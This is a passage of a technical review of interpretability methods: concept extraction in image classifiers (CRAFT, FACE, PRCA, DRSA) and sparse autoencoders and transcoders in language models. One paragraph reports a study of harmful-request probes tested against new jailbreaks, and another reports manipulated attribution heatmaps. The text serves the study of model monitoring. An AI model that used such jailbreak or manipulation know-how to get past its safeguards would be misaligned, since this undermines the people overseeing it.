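| Husky or wolf, biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 1.15 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

ACE is an earlier method that clusters image segments. About 80 people took part in each task, divided among CRAFT, ACE and CRAFT without heatmaps.

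On huskies and wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted the network's output 95.5% of the time by the last round, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. On leaves, CRAFT was barely better than ordinary heatmaps. On foxes, where the aim was to understand complicated errors, no method helped, and people with CRAFT did worse than people with no explanation and ended up guessing. Concepts therefore seem to help most when the network follows a simple rule that people can spot in a few examples.

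The study compared CRAFT with ACE and with heatmaps, but not with PCA. It supports using NMF concepts but does not show how much the non-negativity constraint contributes.

Two smaller tests of recursion involved 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. Participants first looked for the odd one out among five crops, four of which shared a concept or sub-concept. Experts found it 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance. The other participants found it 61.1% and 67.0% of the time (p = 0.043). Participants then saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with its sub-concept or with the wider concept. About 75% chose the sub-concept. This is unsurprising because the crops in a sub-concept should be more alike, and it doesn't show that people could say what the sub-concept was.

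Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label. They also ran CRAFT on a network with random weights and found that the concepts were mostly about colour. CRAFT can therefore produce coherent groups of crops from an untrained network, but these groups were very different from the trained network's.

### A penalty for changed predictions

NMF tries to rebuild the activations accurately but does not consider what the rest of the network does with them. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a penalty for changes in the prediction:

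$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0} \; \tfrac12 \lVert V - SP \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p \,\|\, q\bigr) .$$

Here $p$ contains the class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and $q$ contains those it computes from the rebuilt ones. The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The network's own weights stay fixed.

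Bhusal and colleagues argue that a small reconstruction error does not guarantee a small change in prediction. Suppose the score for "train" minus the score for "bus" is $10v_1 + 5v_2$, where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the activations in three channels. NMF penalises an error of 0.5 equally in $v_1$ and $v_3$. The error in $v_3$ does not affect this difference, but the error in $v_1$ changes it by 5, which multiplies the odds of "train" against "bus" by about 150.

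Their claim that low reconstruction error "offers no control over predictions" is slightly too strong. In a given network with a linear last layer, a score can change by at most the length of the error times the length of the weight vector, so a reconstruction error close enough to zero guarantees nearly unchanged scores. But with errors as large as those in the earlier comparison, the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

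The KL divergence gives a bound that does not depend on the weights. By a result called Pinsker's inequality,

$$\sum_c |p_c - q_c| \le \sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)} ,$$

where the sum runs over all classes. In one test on 10,000 ImageNet images, the average divergence was 0.302, which gives a bound of 0.777. The average total change was 0.532, so about 27% of the probability still moved from one class to another.

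Bhusal and colleagues demonstrated this problem on images that ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet50, had classified correctly. They rebuilt the images' activations with each method. For the class "train", the network got only 40% of the images right from CRAFT's rebuilt activations. With FACE, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class tested. For "English springer", a dog breed, the activations rebuilt by CRAFT and ICE still led to the right label, but the probabilities changed considerably.

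The table gives the main results for ResNet-34 with 25 concepts. Insertion measures how quickly accuracy recovers as concepts are added back, and deletion measures how much accuracy falls as they are removed. Higher scores are better for both. The Gini index measures how unevenly importance is spread over the concepts.

| Data | Method | KL divergence | Squared error | Insertion | Deletion | Gini |
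|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.296 | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.451 | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.220 | 0.497 | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.596 | 0.308 | 0.883 | 0.632 | 0.623 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.600 | 0.457 | 0.861 | 0.691 | 0.874 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.458 | 0.462 | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.947 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.148 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 0.662 |
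| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.498 | 0.953 | 0.604 | 0.901 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.021 | 0.375 | 0.971 | 0.635 | 0.928 |

COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes. The CelebA task had four classes, three for hair colour and one for "wearing hat". ICE had the smallest squared error on all three datasets, but FACE had the smallest change in predictions, which supports the claim that the two measures can disagree.

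The penalty's role in FACE's advantage is less certain. Bhusal and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ for ImageNet and COCO. In the test on 10,000 ImageNet images, the divergence was 0.302 both at this setting and at $10^{-25}$, where the penalty has practically no effect. Stronger penalties increased the divergence, apparently because the optimisation no longer worked well. However, another comparison in the paper suggests that the penalty does matter, since replacing it with the squared difference in class scores raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.315.

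How the optimisation is done makes a large difference. For the class "golf", starting from random values instead of a decomposition of the activations raised the divergence from 0.09 to 1.49 and cut the deletion score from 0.92 to 0.39. CRAFT also starts from a decomposition but uses a different algorithm from FACE, so running FACE with $\lambda = 0$ would show how much of its improvement over CRAFT comes from the penalty. The best evidence for the penalty is on CelebA, where making it much stronger improved the scores and FACE's divergence was about a fifth of CRAFT's.

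### Simple explanations and understandable ones

Bhusal and colleagues did not test FACE with people, and they name this as a limitation. They use the Gini index as a measure of simplicity, on the grounds that an explanation with a few dominant concepts is easier to take in. With importance scores $I_1 \le \dots \le I_n$, the index is

$$\frac{\sum_i (2i - n - 1)\, I_i}{n \sum_i I_i} .$$

It is 0 when all concepts are equally important. When one concept has all the importance, it is $(n-1)/n$, or 0.96 for 25 concepts.

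FACE's score of 0.947 on COCO is very close to that maximum. The formula implies that, on average, the top concept for a class has at least 84% of the total importance. The insertion and deletion scores are consistent with this. The insertion score of 0.971 is nearly the highest possible, which requires the first concept to restore almost all the accuracy by itself. The deletion score is also close to its maximum, so removing one or two concepts is enough to destroy the prediction.

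An explanation like this is simple, but it may not be very informative. If one concept is both sufficient and necessary for "train", it may be little more than the average activation pattern of train photographs, like the always-active concepts in FaCT. A reader would probably still name the concept after whatever its highest-scoring crops show, such as a wheel or a carriage window.

This makes the examples in the paper hard to judge. For photographs labelled "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept highlights hair, ICE's highlights the forehead, and FACE's highlights other parts of the face. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that the network relies on facial features. It might do so because grey hair and an older face usually go together. Changing only the hair colour in the photographs would test this.

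Another limitation of the Gini index is that it depends only on the importance scores, so replacing the example images with random ones would not change it. ICE's matching task would show whether people can recognise FACE's concepts, and CRAFT's prediction task would show whether the concepts help people predict the network's behaviour. The prediction task matters more here, because a concept that covers a whole class might be easy to recognise but useless for predicting mistakes. FACE's evaluation used only images that the network had classified correctly, so it could not have included such mistakes anyway.

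## Choosing directions by their effect on the prediction

PCA picks the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, whether or not the rest of the network responds to them. In photographs of basketball games, for example, the activations might vary a lot with the lighting while the score for "basketball" stays the same. A lighting component would then rank first but explain nothing about the prediction.

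FACE takes the network's response into account by penalizing changed predictions. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) presents two methods that use the response to choose the directions in the first place. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the few directions that contribute most to a class score. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides all the directions at a layer into groups and draws a separate heatmap for each group.

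Both methods need an attribution method to measure contributions. Chormai and colleagues mostly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

### Passing a score back through the network

LRP starts from the class score and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. The amount that arrives at a neuron is the neuron's relevance. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and is connected to neuron $k$ in the next layer with weight $w_{jk}$, the simplest rule is

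$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k .$$

Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each added to its input. A component's contribution passes to wavelengths in much the same way.

Suppose a neuron with relevance 4 has two inputs. The first has activation 2 and weight 3, so it adds 6. The second has activation 1 and weight −2, so it adds −2. Their relevances are 6 and −2, which sum to 4. If the network adds no constants, the total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores sum to the class score. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* that the calculation takes one backward pass. It therefore needs much less computation than estimating Shapley values.

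The simple rule is unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum. A common variant, LRP-γ, increases the positive weights by a fraction γ before dividing. With γ = 0.5, the weight of 3 in the example becomes 4.5, and the two relevances change to 5.14 and −1.14, which still sum to 4.

### The most relevant direction

To find directions at an intermediate layer, Chormai and colleagues stop the backward pass there. Each position in the image then has a list of activations, $a$, and a relevance, $R_j$, for each activation $a_j$. They define a context vector, $c$, by $c_j = R_j / a_j$, setting $c_j = 0$ for inactive neurons. It describes how strongly the class score responds to each activation. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, $c$ is the list of weights.

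Let the columns of a matrix $U$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. Their joint relevance is

$$R = (U^{\top}a)^{\top}(U^{\top}c) .$$

For a single direction $u$, this is $(u^\top a)(u^\top c)$, the activation along $u$ times the network's response along $u$. The product is zero if the network does not respond to $u$, however large the activations are.

PRCA looks for the directions with the highest average relevance over many images of a class. For one direction,

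$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(u^\top a)(u^\top c)\bigr] = u^\top\,\mathbb{E}[ac^\top]\,u = \tfrac12\,u^\top\,\mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top]\,u .$$

The last step works because $u^\top ac^\top u$ and $u^\top ca^\top u$ are the same number. Maximising this while keeping the length of $u$ at 1 gives

$$\mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top]\,u = \lambda u ,$$

which has the same form as the equation for PCA. The best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$, and its average relevance is $\lambda/2$. The best $d$ directions are the $d$ leading eigenvectors.

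Uncentred PCA, which doesn't subtract the average, is the special case where the network's response to each activation equals the activation itself ($c = a$). The matrix then becomes $2\,\mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$, and its eigenvectors are the directions that uncentred PCA finds.

A small example shows how the two methods can differ. Suppose a layer has two channels and the class score is $4a_1$, so $c = (4, 0)$ for every image. There are two images, with activations (1, 3) and (1, −3). Then

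$$\mathbb{E}[aa^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top] = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

PCA chooses the second channel, which varies a lot but has no effect on the score. PRCA chooses the first channel, whose relevance of 4 is the whole score.

PRCA does not always exclude an ignored channel so cleanly. Many networks have no negative activations, so suppose the second channel is higher by 3 in both images. The activations are now (1, 6) and (1, 0), and the score is still 4. The matrix for PRCA becomes

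$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & 12 \\ 12 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its leading direction is about (0.81, 0.58). More than half a unit of this direction comes from a channel that the network ignores. Its average relevance is 8.3, over twice the actual score, and the perpendicular direction makes up the difference with −4.3. PCA does worse, with a direction of (0.17, 0.99) and a relevance of 2.1. But an analyst who took PRCA's direction as a list of the channels that matter would be wrong about the second one, much as SHAPCA's maps can credit an unused wavelength.

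### Dividing one heatmap into several

For a photograph of a basketball game, an ordinary LRP heatmap for the class "basketball" shows all the evidence together. Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA at an intermediate layer of VGG16, an older image-recognition network, to divide this heatmap into four. They interpret the four as showing the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball.

DRSA divides the directions at the layer into $K$ perpendicular groups, $U_1, \dots, U_K$. To make the heatmap for one group, the analyst passes the class score back to the layer, keeps only the relevance that goes through that group, and passes that relevance back to the pixels.

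The groups contain all the directions between them, so converting the activations into these coordinates and back leaves them unchanged. For the same reason, the groups' relevances add up to the original total:

$$\sum_k R_k = a^\top\Bigl(\sum_k U_kU_k^\top\Bigr)c = a^\top c = \sum_j R_j .$$

The contributions of the level and difference components added up to the full prediction in the same way.

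With LRP, the separate heatmaps also add up to the original heatmap at every pixel, under some assumptions about the network and the rules. Chormai and colleagues can also use Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual one. With these, only the overall totals match, because they approximate the step from the groups to the pixels, which would take too much computation to calculate exactly.

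Random groups would add up just as well, so DRSA also needs a way to find useful ones. It maximises

$$\mathbb{M}^{0.5}_{k}\;\mathbb{M}^{2}_{n}\bigl[\max(0, R_{k,n})\bigr], \qquad \mathbb{M}^{p}[t] = \bigl(\text{mean of } t^p\bigr)^{1/p},$$

where $R_{k,n}$ is the relevance of group $k$ for example $n$. The inner average, over examples, uses $p = 2$ and favours uneven values. It is 2.83 for relevances of 4 and 0, but only 2 for relevances of 2 and 2. A group therefore scores well if it is very relevant to some examples, even if it is irrelevant to others. The outer average, over groups, uses $p = 0.5$ and favours even values. It is 1 for 4 and 0, and 2 for 2 and 2, which stops one group from taking all the relevance.

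This problem has no closed-form solution. Chormai and colleagues start with random groups, improve them in small steps and make the directions perpendicular again after each step. They repeat this from three starting points and keep the best result. The user must choose the number of groups.

Classes can also share groups. With eight groups for six kinds of butterfly, one group responded to white dots, which both monarchs and admirals have, and another to the monarch's orange and black wing texture. An analyst can use such groups to see what two classes have in common and how they differ.

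### Removing patches in order of relevance

Chormai and colleagues evaluated the heatmaps with a version of the deletion test. They divided each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the most relevant patches first, filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. At each stage they ran the full network and recorded the class score. The result is the area under the curve of these scores, so lower is better.

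For PRCA, they based the heatmap on a single direction to see whether that was enough to locate the pixels that matter. The table shows the results with LRP for VGG16 and the newer, more accurate NFNet on 50 ImageNet classes, and for ResNet18 on seven kinds of scene. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Heatmap based on | VGG16 | NFNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
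| One random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

On VGG16, one PRCA direction ranked the patches better than the complete heatmap did. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the other directions contain inhibitory signals, which hide mildly relevant features. However, the complete heatmap did better in four of the six combinations of network and attribution method they tested. On ResNet18, PRCA's lead over PCA is also far smaller than the margin of error, which is up to 0.42.

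On NFNet, PCA did worse than a random direction. Its first direction had an average relevance of −2.22, compared with 6.57 for all directions together. The direction with the largest activations counted against the class on average, so it was a poor guide to which patches supported the prediction.

PRCA's first direction had a relevance of 11.29 on NFNet and 13.63 on VGG16. As in the two-channel example, both values exceed the total for all directions, which was 11.47 on VGG16. They are weak evidence for the method because PRCA is designed to maximise relevance. The patch test is more informative because it measures what happens to the network's output.

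To test DRSA, Chormai and colleagues ranked the image patches separately for each of four heatmaps and removed the top patches from all four rankings together. If the heatmaps show different kinds of evidence, such as the ball, the court and the faces, all of them disappear early. On VGG16, DRSA scored 2.81, compared with 4.07 for four random groups and 5.97 for the undivided heatmap (lower is better). Splitting the heatmap into random groups already gives more than half of DRSA's improvement, so random groups are a fairer comparison than the undivided heatmap.

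A version of DRSA that replaces the context vector with the activations scored 3.20 on VGG16. Using the network's response therefore improved the groups on VGG16, but not on NFNet, where both versions scored 1.96. A possible reason is that the four groups together include every direction, whereas a single PCA direction can miss the relevant ones.

The test favours heatmaps that highlight different places, so a division would gain little from perfectly separating two attributes of the same pixels, such as the colour and block shape of Sixt and colleagues' abstract animals.

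### A watermark on pictures of cartons

ImageNet contains many pictures of cartons with a watermark in Chinese characters, and VGG16 learned to treat the watermark as evidence for the class "carton". Earlier researchers had found this flaw by clustering heatmaps. Chormai and colleagues used it to test whether DRSA could find and reduce a network's reliance on a spurious cue.

They divided the explanation for "carton" into four groups, and the heatmap for one group clearly highlighted the watermark. They then labelled 100 other carton images by hand, 42 of which had the watermark. The relevance of this group distinguished watermarked images from the rest with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best cluster from the earlier approach.

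The group also contained some legitimate evidence. To correct the network, Chormai and colleagues therefore subtracted only the part of the group's relevance that was above its average for cartons:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) - \max\bigl(0,\; R_4(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_4]\bigr) .$$

They tested this on cartons and four classes that VGG16 often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding the watermark to a quarter of the non-carton images lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction raised it by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the network's last layer on watermarked images raised it by 4.8 points, but required creating those images first. On images without added watermarks, the corrected network was as accurate as the original.

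The gain in accuracy is good evidence that the group captures the watermark, because it comes from changing the network's predictions rather than from looking at heatmaps. It is less clear how easily DRSA would reveal an unknown flaw. Chormai and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and someone checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have to inspect 4,000 groups, four per class.

### Problems inherited from the attribution method

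Both methods need access to the activations of at least one of the network's layers, and LRP also needs a suitable rule for every layer. NFNet had no LRP implementation, so Chormai and colleagues had to write one that covered seven patterns of layers.

The choice of LRP rules is also open to dispute. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes LRP as a family of rules and says that analysts should justify their choice for each layer. For NFNet, Chormai and colleagues chose γ = 0.1 over γ = 0.01 because its heatmaps were less noisy and easier to interpret, although it scored slightly worse on faithfulness in the patch test (3.64 against 3.54). Because PRCA and DRSA learn their directions from LRP's relevance scores, this choice can affect the directions as well as the heatmaps.

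LRP heatmaps can also be manipulated. Chormai and colleagues used an existing technique to make tiny changes to photographs of Tibetan terriers. The photographs looked the same and the network's output hardly changed, but the heatmaps came to resemble those of unrelated images. Heatmaps based on the first PRCA direction stayed closer to the originals, but those based on more directions also began to resemble the unrelated heatmaps, so PRCA offers only partial protection. The experiment covered one class and one network.

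Relevance at a single layer also reveals little about how neurons in different layers work together. Xiong and colleagues measured the joint effect of pairs of VGG16 channels in different layers by switching them off separately and together. The sum of the channels' LRP scores was almost uncorrelated with this effect (0.0005). Xiong and colleagues' own method, which tracks the relevance that passes through both channels, had a correlation of 0.53.

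### Whether the chosen directions preserve the prediction

A direction can locate the important pixels without containing enough information for the network to make its prediction. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they used PRCA to train small networks to imitate part of a large one. They looked for directions that increase the gap between the predicted class and the runner-up, and ran a rebuilding test on ResNet18 with several classes of domestic cat.

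With only the leading directions of the original PRCA, the network identified two of the classes reasonably well, but its accuracy on the others was close to zero. The method had favoured the classes that the network predicted by the widest margins. Restoring the original accuracy required including directions with negative relevance, which PRCA ranks last.

Their revised method takes the leading eigenvectors of

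$$\mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top] + \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[aa^\top] + 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}[cc^\top],$$

where $a$ now has its average subtracted. The second term favours directions in which the activations vary, as PCA does, and the third favours directions in which the network's response is strong. The number $\beta$ sets the balance, and as it approaches zero the method becomes PCA. With this version, about 100 directions restored the original accuracy.

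For training small networks, the revised method was hardly better than PCA. Using PCA instead lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points in five of six tasks and raised it by 2 points in the sixth. Each of the five losses was smaller than the largest standard error reported for that task. These networks used many directions, and the choice of method probably matters less when there is room for both the directions with high variance and those with high relevance. An explanation that shows only one or a few directions doesn't have room for both, so the choice probably matters more there.

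### Relevant directions that are hard to name

A relevant direction may not mean anything to a person. PRCA also has a problem that made PCA's directions hard to recognise in the ICE experiment. Reversing $u$ changes the sign of both $u^\top a$ and $u^\top c$, so the relevance stays the same. Two images with opposite activation patterns can therefore both score highly on one direction, and a person comparing them might see nothing in common.

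DRSA's groups are harder still to define, since each can contain many directions. In the patch tests on VGG16, each of the four groups had 128 directions. Of the 50 classes, "zebra" was among those that improved most with DRSA, but Chormai and colleagues could name only three of its four groups: the body, the legs and the top of the body. They called the fourth "other features". They interpreted the heatmaps themselves and did not test whether other people would recognise the same things or could use them to predict the network's output.

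Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that a concept needs two directions, one to detect it in the activations and another to show how the activations change when there is more of it. Suppose a concept adds $\alpha$ times (1, 0) to the activations and an unrelated pattern adds $\beta$ times (1, 1). Measuring along (1, 0) gives $\alpha + \beta$, which mixes the two, while measuring along (1, −1) gives $\alpha$. An analyst would therefore use (1, −1) to find the concept, but move the activations along (1, 0) to test its effect on the prediction. PRCA uses the same direction for both steps.

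Doumanoglou and colleagues learn such pairs without labels. They favour directions that separate the image patches into a few clear groups, and they also use the network's predictions to guide the search. When they change the activations to make the concept detectors uncertain, the network's prediction should become uncertain too. Their directions often scored much better on interpretability than those from PCA and NMF. The scores measure how well the regions each detector picks out match labelled objects, parts and textures in a set of images. A direction could therefore score poorly because the dataset has no label for its concept, even if people would recognise it at once.

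## Sparse learned features in language models

PRCA and DRSA describe a layer with perpendicular directions, so they can use no more directions than the layer has dimensions. A language model may need to represent more things than that. Pythia-70M, a small research model, passes only 512 numbers from layer to layer, but it predicts text with many kinds of content, including surnames, dates, legal terms and computer code.

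A sparse autoencoder (SAE), like the one in FaCT's image classifier, can represent activations using more features than the activations have dimensions, with only a few features active at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are not perpendicular. Features with overlapping directions interfere when they are active together, so each must be active only rarely. Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

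OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) gives a reason to expect sparse features to be readable. Only a small fraction of all concepts matters in any one context, but a model's activations are dense, with most of the numbers in use for every input. PCA scores are dense too, so a reader has to combine many of them to interpret one word. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the reader can ignore every feature that is zero.

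### Encoder, decoder and loss

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. As it processes a token, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. An SAE usually takes in this list of numbers, $x$, at one layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

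$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\bigr), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} .$$

ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, $z$ contains the feature activations, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The two $b$ terms are learned constants. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 ,$$

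the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature activations. A larger $\lambda$ makes more of the activations zero.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and an SAE has three features, for legal terms, dates and French text, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its weights, and the constants are zero. A text with 2 units of the date feature has the activation vector (−1.2, 1.6). Its dot products with the three directions are −1.2, 2 and −0.56. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving (0, 2, 0), from which the decoder rebuilds (−1.2, 1.6) exactly. The table compares this with PCA when the three kinds of text are equally common.

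| Text | Activations | PCA scores | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | (2, 0) | (2.13, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Dates | (−1.2, 1.6) | (−1.07, 1.6) | (0, 2, 0) |
| French | (−1.2, −1.6) | (−1.07, −1.6) | (0, 0, 2) |

PCA and the SAE both reconstruct all three texts without error. But a score of −1.07 on the first principal component could mean dates or French, and the reader needs the second component to tell which. The SAE has more features, but only one is active for each text.

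The encoder in this example makes errors when features occur together. A text with 2 units of legal terms and 1 unit of dates has the activations (1.4, 0.8). The encoder turns these into (1.4, 0, 0), so the date feature is lost and the squared error is 0.64.

The penalty on $z$ also shrinks the activations. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the correct value of 2 for the legal text gives a loss of 0.2, but 1.95 gives 0.1975, so training settles on a value that is slightly too small. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is only the reconstruction error.

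Large SAEs also waste capacity on features that stop activating, which made up as many as 90% of the features in some of Gao and colleagues' experiments. Better starting weights and an extra loss term reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE.

Low reconstruction error and high sparsity do not guarantee a useful explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could give every possible activation pattern a separate feature. It would reconstruct each pattern perfectly with one active feature, but the features would have no structure to interpret.

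### The 2023 comparison with PCA and ICA

Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with directions from PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), random directions and the model's own coordinates. They used language models instead of people to measure readability. GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a feature and wrote a label for it. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five picked at random. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

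In tests of 150 features per method, SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the SAE had almost no advantage. Features in late layers may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which this procedure did not examine.

The scores were modest even where SAEs did best. Among the first five features in layer 1, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

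A second experiment tested the features' effect on the model. Pythia-410M was given sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, and had to predict the recipient's name. Cunningham and colleagues replaced Bob with Vanessa, ran the model again, and copied feature activations from that run into the original one. Copying a few SAE features moved the prediction closer to that of the Vanessa run than copying the same number of principal components did. In image networks, principal components had been more faithful than non-negative factors but harder to recognise. In this work on language models, sparse features were easier to label than principal components and also gave more precise control, although only on one narrow task.

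### What the rebuilt activations lose

When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token equals that of choosing among 25 equally likely tokens.

Gao and colleagues trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million features, on a late layer of GPT-4. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the layer's original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

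The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss from using the SAE with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. If the loss were normally 2 and rose to 12 with zeros, an SAE with a loss of 2.18 would score 98.2%. Because setting the activations to zero damages the model so badly, Gao and colleagues prefer the comparison with training compute. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

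An average loss does not show which information is missing. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one kind of information that matters for safety, namely whether a user's request to a chat model is harmful. They trained linear probes (weighted sums of activations, fitted to labelled examples) on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They then tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

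A probe on the original activations was almost perfect, even on the new material. A probe limited to one SAE feature could not fit the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new material. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. A probe on the activations rebuilt by the SAE, with no limit on the number of features, also did worse on the new material. Smith and colleagues infer that the SAE had discarded relevant information, as FactorECG's autoencoder discarded the height of the R wave.

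### Replacement models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a model's state at one point, but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder describes one step of that computation by approximating an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, with a wider layer in which only a few features are active at a time (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a whole model. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

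$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} ,$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. Putting these reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs produces a replacement model. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, stay the same.

For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The replacement model's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7% and 235 active features per token, so even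 a sparse description can give a reader hundreds of labels for one token.

To explain a model's output on a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes how this replacement adds the reconstruction error back in to keep the original MLP outputs, and fixes the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. Its output matches the original model's exactly by construction, so the match does not show whether the features work the way the original model does.

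The result is a graph of which features activated which others. When the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activated features for outputting their first letters, which in turn activated a feature for outputting "DAG". The graph does not explain why the attention layers attended to those words. It also includes the reconstruction errors as unexplained nodes. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest came from the error nodes.

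Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by switching off features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect, which is good, but some paths in the graphs could still be wrong.

On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, ordinary transcoders, one per layer, show a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merges these into features at layer 1. The merged graph is easier to read, but if the original model does build up the signal step by step, the graph misdescribes how the model works.

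### Scoring a label against new text

SAEs have too many features for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels and other language models score them. Scoring methods often reward labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers every case where the feature fires, so the label's recall is perfect. But if only 10 of every 100 uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "can't", its precision is 10%. They report that an earlier automated score rated such a label highly.

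Several features can also share a label. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found more than 100 features labelled "plural nouns". In the usual test, a language model predicts from the label whether a feature fires on a text. If two features have the same label and fire on the same texts, they must get the same score. A score of 0.95 therefore shows that "plural nouns" predicts when a feature fires, but not how that feature differs from the others with the same label.

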